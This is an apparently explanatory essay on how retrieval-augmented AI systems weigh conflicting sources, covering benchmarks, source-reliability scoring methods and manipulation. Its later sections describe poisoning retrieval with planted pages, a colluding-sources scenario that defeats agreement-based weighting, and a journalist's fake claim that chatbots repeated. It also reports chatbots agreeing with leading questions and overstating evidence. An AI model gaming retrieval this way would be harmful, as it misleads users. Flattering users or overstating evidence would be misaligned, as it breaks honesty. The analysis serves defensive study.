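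Sometimes nearly all the reliable sources make the same mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many leading American newspapers relied heavily on officials and Iraqi exiles, and reported that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Reporters at the Knight Ridder newspapers were more sceptical, but their work was less prominent, so due weight would have favoured the error. Grouping the stories by origin would have reduced the damage by showing how few sources lay behind them. Attribution would also have helped, because it would have produced the true statement "American officials say that Iraq has these weapons".

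Reliable sources can also all leave out the same information. In 2018 a Wikipedia editor declined a draft article on the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show enough independent coverage of her. She won a Nobel Prize a few months later. A system that finds little about a person should say so, without implying that there is little to know.

The gap is much wider for communities that pass on knowledge by word of mouth. In 1854 the explorer John Rae reported what Inuit had told him about John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition, including that some of the starving men had eaten their dead. Charles Dickens attacked the story in his magazine and questioned whether the Inuit should be believed. Cut marks on the crew's bones later supported their account, and in 2014 searchers found one of Franklin's ships in an area where Inuit had reported a wreck. An encyclopedia of the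 1850s that judged views by their prominence in respected publications would probably have sided with Dickens.

One reason Wikipedia's editors prefer published sources is that readers can't check a conversation. Recordings partly solve this. In 2011 a project with Wikimedia Foundation funding recorded people in India and South Africa explaining local customs and games, so that editors could cite the interviews. But citing them conflicts with Wikipedia's ban on original research, because no publisher has checked what the speakers said. A retrieval system doesn't have to adopt that ban. It can treat an archived interview as testimony, name the speaker, and check whether the speaker was in a position to know and whether other families independently tell the same story.

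### When evenly matched sources conflict

Philosophers study disagreement between peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Conciliationists think both friends should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Their opponents think a friend who has reasoned correctly may stand by her answer. One of them, Thomas Kelly, objects that treating the answers as equally likely ignores the original evidence, which may clearly support one answer.

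When two sources disagree, a retrieval system is a third party. If it can check the answer itself, it should, and then side with whichever source got it right. If it can't, and the sources are independent, it should use their likelihood ratios to update the claim's odds. If one report multiplies the odds by 9 and another divides them by 9, the claim returns to its prior odds. A claim that started with a probability of one in a thousand is back at one in a thousand, and calling it a toss-up would be false balance. Averaging the sources' answers can be even worse, because it can produce an answer that neither supports, such as taking 6 tablets when one guideline recommends 4 and another 8.

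Siding with the better argument is riskier when the system can't check the argument by calculation. Models respond strongly to publishers' names, so a model may rate an argument higher because of who published it. The developer could remove the names while the model compares the reasoning, and restore them when it assesses the premises.

### What benchmarks count as a good answer

The right way to report a conflict between sources depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts sort 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results, into five categories by type of conflict. The paper also defines the correct behaviour for each type. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, first with an ordinary prompt and then after the researchers told it the type of conflict.

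| Type and number of queries | Example | Correct behaviour | Ordinary prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict (161) | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers (115) | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research (115) | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarize each view neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
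| Outdated information (62) | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, and mention older ones only as old | 74.2%, with misinformation | 80.3%, with misinformation |
| Misinformation (5) | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source | See above | See above |

The model gave only one view or strongly favoured one on real controversies, but often hedged or offered several answers on settled questions. A general instruction to be more balanced could therefore make it hedge more on settled questions. The model did much better when it knew which type of question it was answering, which suggests that it could describe a controversy fairly but often failed to recognize one.

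This benchmark tests for neutrality but not for due weight. An answer could pass even if it gave a well-tested treatment and a doubtful one a paragraph each.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 406 of the same queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because real misinformation was rare in the data, the researchers took 96 sets of results that agreed and changed one page in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, and 3.1% of the originals. Removing the pages' publication dates made no measurable difference to its accuracy. It apparently recognizes old information from phrases such as "as of 2022", so it may miss an old page that contains no such phrase.

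Scores for the answers themselves depend heavily on the grader. In this later study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.4% on conflicting opinions with an ordinary prompt, far above the earlier 36.2%. Its reasoning mode was off, and a more lenient grading model probably explains much of the difference. When the researchers told the model the predicted type of conflict, its score across all the queries improved with one grader but not with another.

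Real searches can involve several kinds of conflict at once. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built 500 queries with an average of 2.2 valid answers each, and added false and irrelevant documents to many of them. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a planted document contains the false answer 1998. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. The best score was 34.4%, from Llama 3.3 70B with a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. Giving the same model all the documents together scored 32.6%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

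The researchers also varied how many documents supported each valid answer. As one answer gained documents, models became more likely to leave out the other. Due weight is the wrong rule here because the two answers don't compete, and the professor's birth year is still correct even if fewer pages mention it. A system should first work out whether its sources disagree or are discussing different things, and consider prominence only if they disagree.

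### False certainty

Several recent studies have found that AI systems turn mixed evidence into firm conclusions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research agents, which search many documents and write long reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another looked for exceptions and contrary findings. A third model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence.

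On each of four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions from each of the seven systems were materially stronger than their sources justified. The proportion was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A model that searches for exceptions will find them for almost any claim, so the absolute figures may be too high. But the same procedure produced very different results for different systems, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

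*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave models documents that disagreed about 100 controversial subjects and asked for short reports. It then measured the share of claims in each report that some documents supported and others contradicted. A claim could avoid being contradicted by including the necessary qualification, such as "most people should be vaccinated, but some allergies rule it out". On average, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports conflicted with at least one document. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts reduced this only to 50.2%.

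The measure treats all documents equally, a serious weakness that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If nine health agencies say that vaccines don't cause autism and one conspiracy site says they do, a report that states the agencies' conclusion plainly gets a worse score than one that hedges. The measure may also penalize good attribution. "Smith reports a benefit" and "Jones reports none" can count as two contradicted claims, even though together they describe the dispute fairly. A developer who trained a model to improve this score could teach it false balance.

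*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar standard to test commercial services. Five research agents answered 168 debate questions, and 54.7% to 94.8% of their answers were one-sided, depending on the agent. Fewer than 20% were both one-sided and highly confident. Some of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and GPT-5's agent sometimes agreed with the user whichever way the question leaned, which is a real fault. But an answer passed if it contained one statement on each side, so an answer could pass by adding a token objection or fail for firmly correcting a false premise.

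Systems can also abandon a correct answer too easily. *DRNoise* (2026) found that a single plausible but false document could lead research agents to give up conclusions they had previously got right, sometimes even after they had retrieved the evidence against that document.

### False balance

The clearest evidence of false balance comes from health advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that in February 2025 researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each and judged about half of the answers problematic. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* reports that, when asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, the chatbots often said that the alternatives were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed users to clinics that offer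 them. One sentence of warning followed by a long list of options gives the options more weight than the evidence supports.

That figure of one half covers inaccurate and incomplete answers as well as false balance, so it isn't a rate of false balance alone. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* says that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The models are also nearly two years old.

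Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether three small open-weight models shift towards false balance when a user doubts the science on climate change, vaccines or evolution, and found no general shift. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. The models answered without searching, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react if a sceptical user's query also brought up sceptical pages.

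Some developers and researchers now write standards that penalize both faults. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) list false balance as a form of bias, along with presenting a partisan opinion as though everyone agreed with it. They also cover slanted attribution, such as calling one side's source "the respected analyst" and the other's "the partisan blogger". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a different standard of neutrality for each kind of question. For example, a model should correct a false premise but give a balanced answer about what a government ought to do.

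Questions of value need their own standard because evidence alone can't settle them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that an answer is neutral if people on opposite sides approve of it about equally. In a large study of 20 controversial issues in the United States, approval of balanced answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took one side. But approval would be a poor test for factual questions, because people who believe a myth may well prefer an answer that treats it as an open question.

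## Weighting rules: ways to build reliability into retrieval

A system can report a disagreement fairly only if the right pages reach the model and each page has the right influence on the answer. A weighting rule uses judgements about sources to set that influence. It can remove sources before the search, change their rank afterwards, or give the model information about them. The judgements may come from raters such as Wikipedia's editors, comparisons between sources, feedback on earlier answers, or the user.

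### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist keeps named sources out of the index or the search results, while an allowlist lets in only named sources. Both cost almost nothing to run, and if the developer publishes the list, anyone can see which sources it blocks or allows.

An allowlist works best when a few publishers cover the whole subject. A hospital's assistant that answers from the hospital's own protocols and national guidelines loses little by ignoring the rest of the web. A blocklist works best against sites that invent so much that all their pages are too risky to use. Wikipedia's deprecated sources, such as the *Daily Mail*, are natural candidates, but a system that removed all the *Daily Mail*'s pages could not check whether the paper had printed a particular story. A better blocklist would stop the system from using a page as evidence for facts but still let it use the page to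 answer questions about the source itself.

Lists also treat a doubtful source as either good or worthless. Pan, Cao and colleagues argue in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) that discarding doubtful documents loses useful information. Their model received every document with a credibility label, and on six sets of questions it beat models that received only the documents left after discarding. But they had trained only their own model for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding.

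### A source prior in the ranking

Ranking allows finer distinctions. A source prior is a reliability score that a source gets before anyone has looked at its particular document. In July 2026 Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested perhaps the simplest way to use one. Their system finds the 15 documents most similar to the question, multiplies each document's similarity by the prior for its kind of source, and keeps the top five:

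score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

The prior λ(s) is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news outlets, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A page of unknown origin with a similarity of 0.80 therefore scores 0.28 (0.35 × 0.80), slightly less than a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.30.

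The researchers tried this on 120 health documents and ten questions. On average, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. They had also planted ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, and the share of these in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. The planted share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. It can rise because a planted post with the user-generated prior of 0.40 can overtake an honest page of unknown origin, which has a prior of 0.35.

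The drop in planted documents was too small to explain the large gain in relevance. The researchers judged relevance by topic, so most of the gain must have come from the better-rated kinds of source being on topic more often in this collection, which may not be true of others. The test was also easy in one respect, because the metadata correctly labelled every planted document as AI-generated or user-generated. The paper acknowledges that an adversary could give misleading text a more respectable label.

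The researchers chose the priors by hand, and the results depend on them. On four of the questions, the relevant share was 80% when the highest and lowest priors were 0.65 apart and 55% when they were 0.25 apart. Similarity alone gave 50%. All these figures are rough because there were so few questions.

Other systems add the two scores instead of multiplying them. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use

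r = ατ + (1 − α)s

where τ is a document's trust score, s is its relevance to the question, and α sets the balance between them. Multiplication keeps an irrelevant document near zero however good its source is, but addition may not. With α at 0.6, a fully trusted document with a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.68 and beats a fully relevant one with a trust score of 0.4, which scores 0.64. Li and Chen got their best answers at 0.6, and slightly worse ones when α was very high.

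The right balance also depends on how much the sources overlap. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave reliability half the weight when all the sources covered the same documents. They reduced it to a fifth when each source held different documents, because a higher weight would have brought up irrelevant documents from the most reliable source.

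A developer could set separate priors for different kinds of claim, such as a government's statistics and its denials of misconduct, but would then need evidence to set many more priors.

### Labels for the model to use

A system can also label a passage, for example as "low credibility", and let the model decide how to use it, which works only if the model takes the label into account. Labels suit doubtful but useful documents, since the model can attribute their claims or look for confirmation.

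Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to the name of a source. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them the number a news site had given, and measured how much each model changed its answer. The 132 sites varied in reliability, according to a composite of existing ratings. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 0 means no relationship. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though that effect was small too. Larger and newer models did no better.

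Four in five of the numbers were false, even when the site was reliable, so a model that knew the right answer had good reason to ignore the site. The result may therefore understate how well models use reliable sources in practice. It is also compatible with what Schuster and colleagues found, since a model may favour governments over anonymous users but make little use of differences between news sites.

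When the researchers told the models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers, the correlation rose to about 0.09. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, correlating with the composite at 0.41. But the models only partly applied them, since the size of their changes correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. Liu and colleagues similarly had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b assess the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers, which raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

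Pan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that models made poor use of explicit labels. They graded each document high, medium or low by taking the lower of two grades, one for relevance and recency and one for source reliability. In a news quiz where three-quarters of the articles were fake, adding the grades raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered the largest Llama 2 model's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

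The researchers then trained models on about 15,000 examples whose answers came with explanations that referred to the grades. On the same quiz, Mistral 7B scored 31.5% with grades but no training, and 61.3% after training. The grades in training reflected only relevance, so the model had learned to use grades in general and could apply this to the reliability of sources. A model trained to follow grades will also follow wrong ones, but the quiz had none, because the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves and marked them low.

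Li and Chen compared labelling with reranking using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. The share of responses that contained the correct answer was 28% with neither method, 35% when the prompt included each document's trust score, 41% when the scores affected only the ranking, and 46% with both. Reranking helped more, probably because it kept most of the false documents away from the model, and the labels then reduced the influence of those that remained. Telling the model to rely on trust scores that the researchers had not yet optimized didn't help.

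### From links to facts

All these rules need reliability scores, but nobody has rated most of the web. Search engines were the first to compute a substitute on a large scale. PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on, scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. This measures popularity more than accuracy. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, checked 15 well-known gossip websites and found that 14 had PageRank scores in the top 15%.

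Truth discovery, the database research that also produced methods for detecting copying, compares sources' claims about the same facts. The simplest method picks the answer given by the most sources. A more refined method gives more weight to sources that have agreed with the chosen answers, then recalculates the weights and answers until they stop changing. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines, along with one that scores each source separately for each subject.

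Dong and colleagues, then at Google, applied this idea to the web. Their software extracted 2.8 billion statements from web pages, each consisting of a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. It initially set every source's accuracy to 80% and used those values to estimate which statements were true. It then reset each source's accuracy to the average probability that its statements were true, and repeated the process. The software also had to estimate its own extraction errors, which were far more common than errors on the pages, to avoid marking down a website for a sentence the software had misread.

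The accuracy scores had almost no relationship to PageRank. All 15 gossip sites fell in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 random sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twelve of the 100 failed because too many of their statements were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films keeps stating that the films are in Hindi. A high score based on easy facts is therefore weak evidence that a site's harder claims are accurate.

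The method scored 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in its collection, because the others had fewer than five statements that the software had extracted with high confidence. Many good pages, such as careful essays or accounts of a repair, contain few facts of the required form. Language models have since made it much easier to compare ordinary text. For example, *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of retrieved documents from how similar their contents are, without human labels.

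### RA-RAG: a vote weighted by past agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted the iterated vote to retrieval systems. Their method, Reliability-Aware RAG or RA-RAG, scores the sources before any user asks a question:

1. Write test questions based on the sources' documents. If one page blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, a suitable question is "What causes COVID-19?"
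2. Have a language model answer every question separately for each source, using only that source's documents. Replace answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Give every source a weight of 1.
4. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer. The answer with the largest total wins.
5. Score each source by the proportion of its answers, leaving out "I don't know", that match the winners. Call this proportion w.
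6. Rescale the score to a new weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the greatest number of different answers the sources could give.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the weights stop changing.

The rescaling gives no weight to a source that does only as well as chance. With two possible answers, a source that matches the winning answer half the time gets a weight of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from the highest weight down until it finds four with a relevant answer, then takes a weighted vote among them. In the paper's example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The two that gave 2018 scored 0.26 and 0.32, for weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The one that gave 2017 scored 0.89, for a weight of 4.34, so the system correctly answers November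 2017.

The main experiments used simulated sources and three sets of 1,600 questions, 200 of which were used to estimate reliability. In the hardest version, each of nine sources gave true information either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on one set with the model Llama 3 8B.

| Sources that were mostly false | Ordinary retrieval | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
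|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were mostly false. It could do this because each false source in the simulation independently picked one of nine wrong answers. Two of them would therefore choose the same one only a ninth of the time, while the honest sources kept agreeing on the truth. The experiment shows that the method copes with many careless sources, but it doesn't test sources that coordinate their lies.

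Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They took 388 claims by one politician and 104 by the other from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and they themselves checked 244 of the account's posts. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini used 20 Google News results to decide whether it was true.

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Actual share |
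|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| X account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates put the three in the right order and came fairly close to the actual figures. The method was right about 95% and 93% of the two politicians' individual claims, but only 80% of the account's posts, because fewer outlets had covered such recent news. This was easier than rating an unknown website, because journalists had written a lot about the politicians' claims, quite possibly including fact checks, and Google News had already chosen the outlets. The researchers acknowledge that specialized subjects have fewer sources to compare.

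The method is practical to run. With 1,000 sources, asking all of them would take 1,000 calls to the model per question. Stopping after four relevant answers cut this to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor. The developer must repeat this periodically, and a hacked account keeps its good score until the next estimate.

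### Two colluders against three honest sources

Rating sources by agreement is circular, because a source's score depends on the winning answers, which in turn depend on the sources' scores. To see how this can fail, suppose five sources answer five yes-or-no test questions and then the target question that the user cares about. With two possible answers, a source's weight is twice its accuracy minus one.

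| Source | Test questions answered correctly | Accuracy | Weight | Answer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 1, 2, 3 | 3/5 | 0.2 | True |
| Honest B | 3, 4, 5 | 3/5 | 0.2 | True |
| Honest C | 1, 2, 4 | 3/5 | 0.2 | True |
| Colluder D | All | 5/5 | 1 | False |
| Colluder E | All | 5/5 | 1 | False |

The correct answer wins every test question by at least three votes to two, so the method measures everyone's accuracy correctly. The colluders then win the weighted vote on the target question by 2 to 0.6, although a plain vote would have given the right answer by three to two. Counting the colluders once, as copies of each other, wouldn't help, since a single weight of 1 still beats 0.6.

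Now suppose that the colluders lie on all five test questions too. On each of questions 1 to 4, one honest source is mistaken and votes with them, so the false answer wins three to two. On question 5 the false answer wins four to one. Judged against these winners, the colluders again get perfect scores and weights of 1, so the method doesn't distinguish a pair that always lies from one that is always right. The honest sources each match only two of the five winners, so their weights fall to −0.2.

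Anchor questions, whose answers a person has verified independently of the sources, would fix this second failure. The colluders would score zero out of five and get weights of −1, the honest sources' weights would return to 0.2, and the true answer would win on the target question. But anchors would not fix the first failure, because the colluders answered all the test questions correctly, and more questions of the same kind would only strengthen their record.

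The anchors would have to include questions the colluders have a reason to lie about. A supplement seller's accuracy about the chemical formula of vitamin C doesn't indicate how accurate it is about vitamin C and cancer. The developer could also cap the weight of any one source. With a cap of 0.25, the honest sources would outweigh the colluders by 0.6 to 0.5, but the cap would also waste most of the value of a truly excellent source.

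### Spreading human judgements to other sources

Dong and colleagues used anchors on a large scale. They set the sources' starting scores by comparing their statements with Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and things, instead of assuming that all sources were 80% accurate. In one version of their model, this roughly halved the error in its estimates of which statements were true, from 0.105 to 0.054. The real gain was probably smaller, because many of the labels they used to measure that error also came from Freebase.

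Li and Chen start from people's judgements of a small number of documents and spread them to the rest. Their software links documents that agree, contradict each other or come from the same source. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that keep the total of these penalties as low as possible:

- For each pair that agrees or shares a source: w(τᵢ − τⱼ)², which is smallest when the two scores are equal.
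- For each pair that conflicts: w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)², which is smallest when one score is as far above 0.5 as the other is below it.
- For each document that people have judged: (τᵢ − y)², where y is close to 1 if they found it reliable and close to 0 if they didn't.

In the first two penalties, w is the software's confidence in the link. If people mark a document as reliable, the score of any document that contradicts it moves towards 0, and so does the score of any document that supports the contradicting one. Without these human judgements, replacing every score τ with 1 − τ would leave the total penalty unchanged, so the calculation could divide the documents into two groups but not determine which was right.

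The researchers tested this on three collections of roughly 800 to 1,000 documents, to which they had added generated false ones. With labels for 30% of the documents, the share of true documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the collection and search method. Labels for 10% gave much of the improvement in answers, and the method still helped when 40% of the labels were wrong.

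But the wrong labels were random, whereas people who want to promote a source would all err in its favour. In two of the collections, the researchers also had to invent the sources, and they assigned true and false documents to different ones, so a label on one document revealed a lot about others from the same source. In one test, removing the links between documents from the same source lowered the share of true documents in the top five from 92% to 79%, which was still above the 62% reached when labels didn't spread between documents at all.

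Computing time would limit the method on the open web. The software compared every pair of documents, which took between 10 and 18 minutes, and ten times as many documents would mean about a hundred times as many pairs.

### Scores that change with feedback

A system can also learn from the answers it gives. In the design that Lu and colleagues published in November 2025, data owners keep their own documents. Every source starts with a reliability score of 10, and no central operator controls the scores. For each question, the system draws several sources at random, favouring those whose documents have been useful before, and ranks their documents by a mix of relevance and reliability.

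After the model answers, the system estimates how much each document contributed, for example by leaving out sentences and measuring how much the answer changes. If the user says the answer was correct, the system adds each document's contribution to its source's score, and if the user says it was wrong, the system subtracts it. The system logs each change on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. In October 2025, logging a change cost about 2.6 cents, or 1.1 cents each in batches of 20.

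The researchers tested this with six simulated sources whose documents they had corrupted to different degrees. When all six covered the same documents, the system learned to use the clean source for more than 80% of its documents, up from about 40% at first. Accuracy with a small Llama model was 42.7%, compared with 30.6% for a system that ignored reliability and 44.2% for one with only clean documents. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the cleanest source often had nothing relevant.

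We can confirm from the log that the system applied its rule to the feedback, but not that the feedback was right. The correct answers were known in the experiment, whereas someone who asks which of two medicines is safer usually can't tell whether the reply was correct, and may approve of it because it was clear or welcome. Feedback is much better evidence when the user soon finds out whether the answer was right, as with opening hours or instructions for resetting a synthesizer.

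Adding up points also favours established sources. Suppose each source starts with 10 points, gains one for every correct answer it helps with and loses one for every wrong answer. A source with 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones would score 610, while a newcomer with nine correct and one wrong would score only 18, despite its better record. Dividing by the number of answers would fix this, as long as the system also allowed for how little evidence it has about the newcomer.

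### Lists chosen by the user

Users could also choose the ratings. Pan and colleagues suggest customizing credibility grades to produce personalized answers. Few people would want to grade thousands of websites, but they could subscribe to lists that others maintain, as users of ad blockers already do. A doctor might choose a list from a medical college, and a school one from a library association.

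User-chosen lists are most useful when people disagree about standards. People who disagree about whether the Anti-Defamation League's definition of antisemitism is too broad will also disagree about how to rate its statistics, and a system with only one list has to adopt one side's rating. Letting users choose among several lists prevents any single rater from deciding what everyone reads.

Users may choose lists that confirm what they already believe. Someone convinced that vaccines cause autism could choose a list that excludes every health agency, and would then get confident answers with citations. Most users will probably never change the default list, so it still needs to be good.

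A developer could reduce the danger by letting a user's list add sources and change their rank, but not hide strong evidence against the answer. The system could also work out the answer twice, once with the user's list and once with the default, and tell the user when the two answers differ. This would roughly double the computation needed for the final steps, so the developer might do it only for questions about health, money or accusations against people.

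### Unrated sources and newcomers

The rules differ most in how they treat sources that nobody has rated.

| Rule | Unrated sources | Newcomers | Transparency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Lets them all in | Lets them in until someone objects | High, if published | Keeping the list up to date |
| Allowlist | Shuts them all out | Shuts them out until someone approves them | High, if published | Approving sources |
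| Prior in the ranking | Gives them a default score | Keeps the default until someone rates them | High, if the developer publishes the formula and scores | Rating sources |
| Labels for the model | Marks them as unknown | Marks them as unknown until someone rates them | Users can see the labels but not their effect | Rating sources, and perhaps training the model |
| Agreement | Scores those that overlap with other sources | Needs enough overlapping claims first | Low, since every score depends on the others | Computing time |
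| Feedback | Scores those that it uses or can link to judged documents | Starts them at a default score | Good, if each change is on record | Judgements from people who know the answers |
| User's list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | High for the user who chose it | The user's effort |

A poorly chosen default score can give site operators a reason to mislabel their sites. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assign unknown sources a prior of 0.35, below the 0.40 they assign user-generated pages. An honest site with missing metadata would therefore score higher if its operator labeled it a forum.

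A sounder method starts every new source at the average for similar sources and changes the score as evidence arrives:

score = (m × p + number of claims found true) / (m + number of claims checked)

Here p is the average accuracy of similar sources, and m is the number of checks this average counts as. If p is 0.6 and m is 10, one accurate claim raises a new site's score from 60% to 64%. For a site with 100 true claims out of 1,000 checked, one more accurate claim raises the score from 10.5% to 10.6%. The formula still assumes that the checked claims resemble those the system will rely on, and this was not true of the colluders' answers to the test questions.

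New sources also need a chance to be used. A system that always takes the five highest-scoring documents may never use a new source, and so never gather evidence of its reliability. This happened when Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their priors change with simulated feedback. Four of the eight kinds of source, including blogs and unknown sources, never reached the top five, so their priors never changed. Lu and colleagues' random draw reduces this problem. A developer could also reserve one of the five places for an unrated source when a mistake would do little harm. For riskier questions, the system could check unrated sources' claims in the background and leave those sources out of its answers until they had a record.

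## Manipulation: how sources are made to look reliable

When a score decides which pages reach a model, people can profit by raising the scores of their own pages. Manipulation means producing or altering sources so that a weighting rule gives them more influence than they merit. A clinic that invents a study of its own treatment is manipulating, but one that puts its opening hours in a format software can read is not, because it deserves to be believed about its hours.

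### What a sign of reliability is worth

AI systems can rarely observe a source's reliability directly, so they use signs of it, and a sign is useful roughly to the extent that unreliable sources find it hard to fake. Suppose that 80% of reliable health sites name a medical reviewer, and only 10% of unreliable ones do. A named reviewer is then 8 times as common on reliable sites as on unreliable ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 8. If half of the other unreliable sites invent a reviewer, the share of unreliable sites with one rises to 55%. The ratio falls to 0.80/0.55, or about 1.5, so a named reviewer becomes much weaker evidence of reliability even though the reliable sites are as good as before.

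The best signs of reliability are easy for reliable sources to get and hard for others. A long public record of correct forecasts is one, since a good forecaster gets it just by doing the job. A high price alone isn't enough, because a $10,000 badge would keep out most spammers but also the retired engineer with a useful page about one type of pump. The economist Michael Spence made a similar point in 1973 when he argued that employers learn something from a university degree only if it is harder for less able people to get.

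The cost of faking a sign of reliability also has to be compared with the gain. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. A sign that costs a few thousand dollars to fake would easily deter a prankster, but not someone expecting to make that much. A retrieval system should therefore trust the same sign less on questions where a false answer pays well.

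### A false claim about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get AI systems to repeat a false claim. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote an article ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs and published it on his own website, which gets little traffic. He put himself first, cited a South Dakota contest that never took place, and filled the rest of the list with invented people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact.

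The test shows that the assistants would state a claim as fact when its only source was a self-published page in which the author praised himself. It doesn't show that one web page could change an assistant's answer about aspirin, because he chose an easy question. His page was relevant, and nothing contradicted it, since no honest page had any reason to discuss the question.

Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks this was because more pages repeated his claim by then, including a few blog posts and his own BBC report, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, the debunking helped the claim. A system that counts pages needs to distinguish those that assert a claim from those that quote it to reject it.

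After the BBC report, Gizmodo found that ChatGPT and Google no longer named Germain as a champion. But correcting one answer does not fix the weakness. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of them and their routines.

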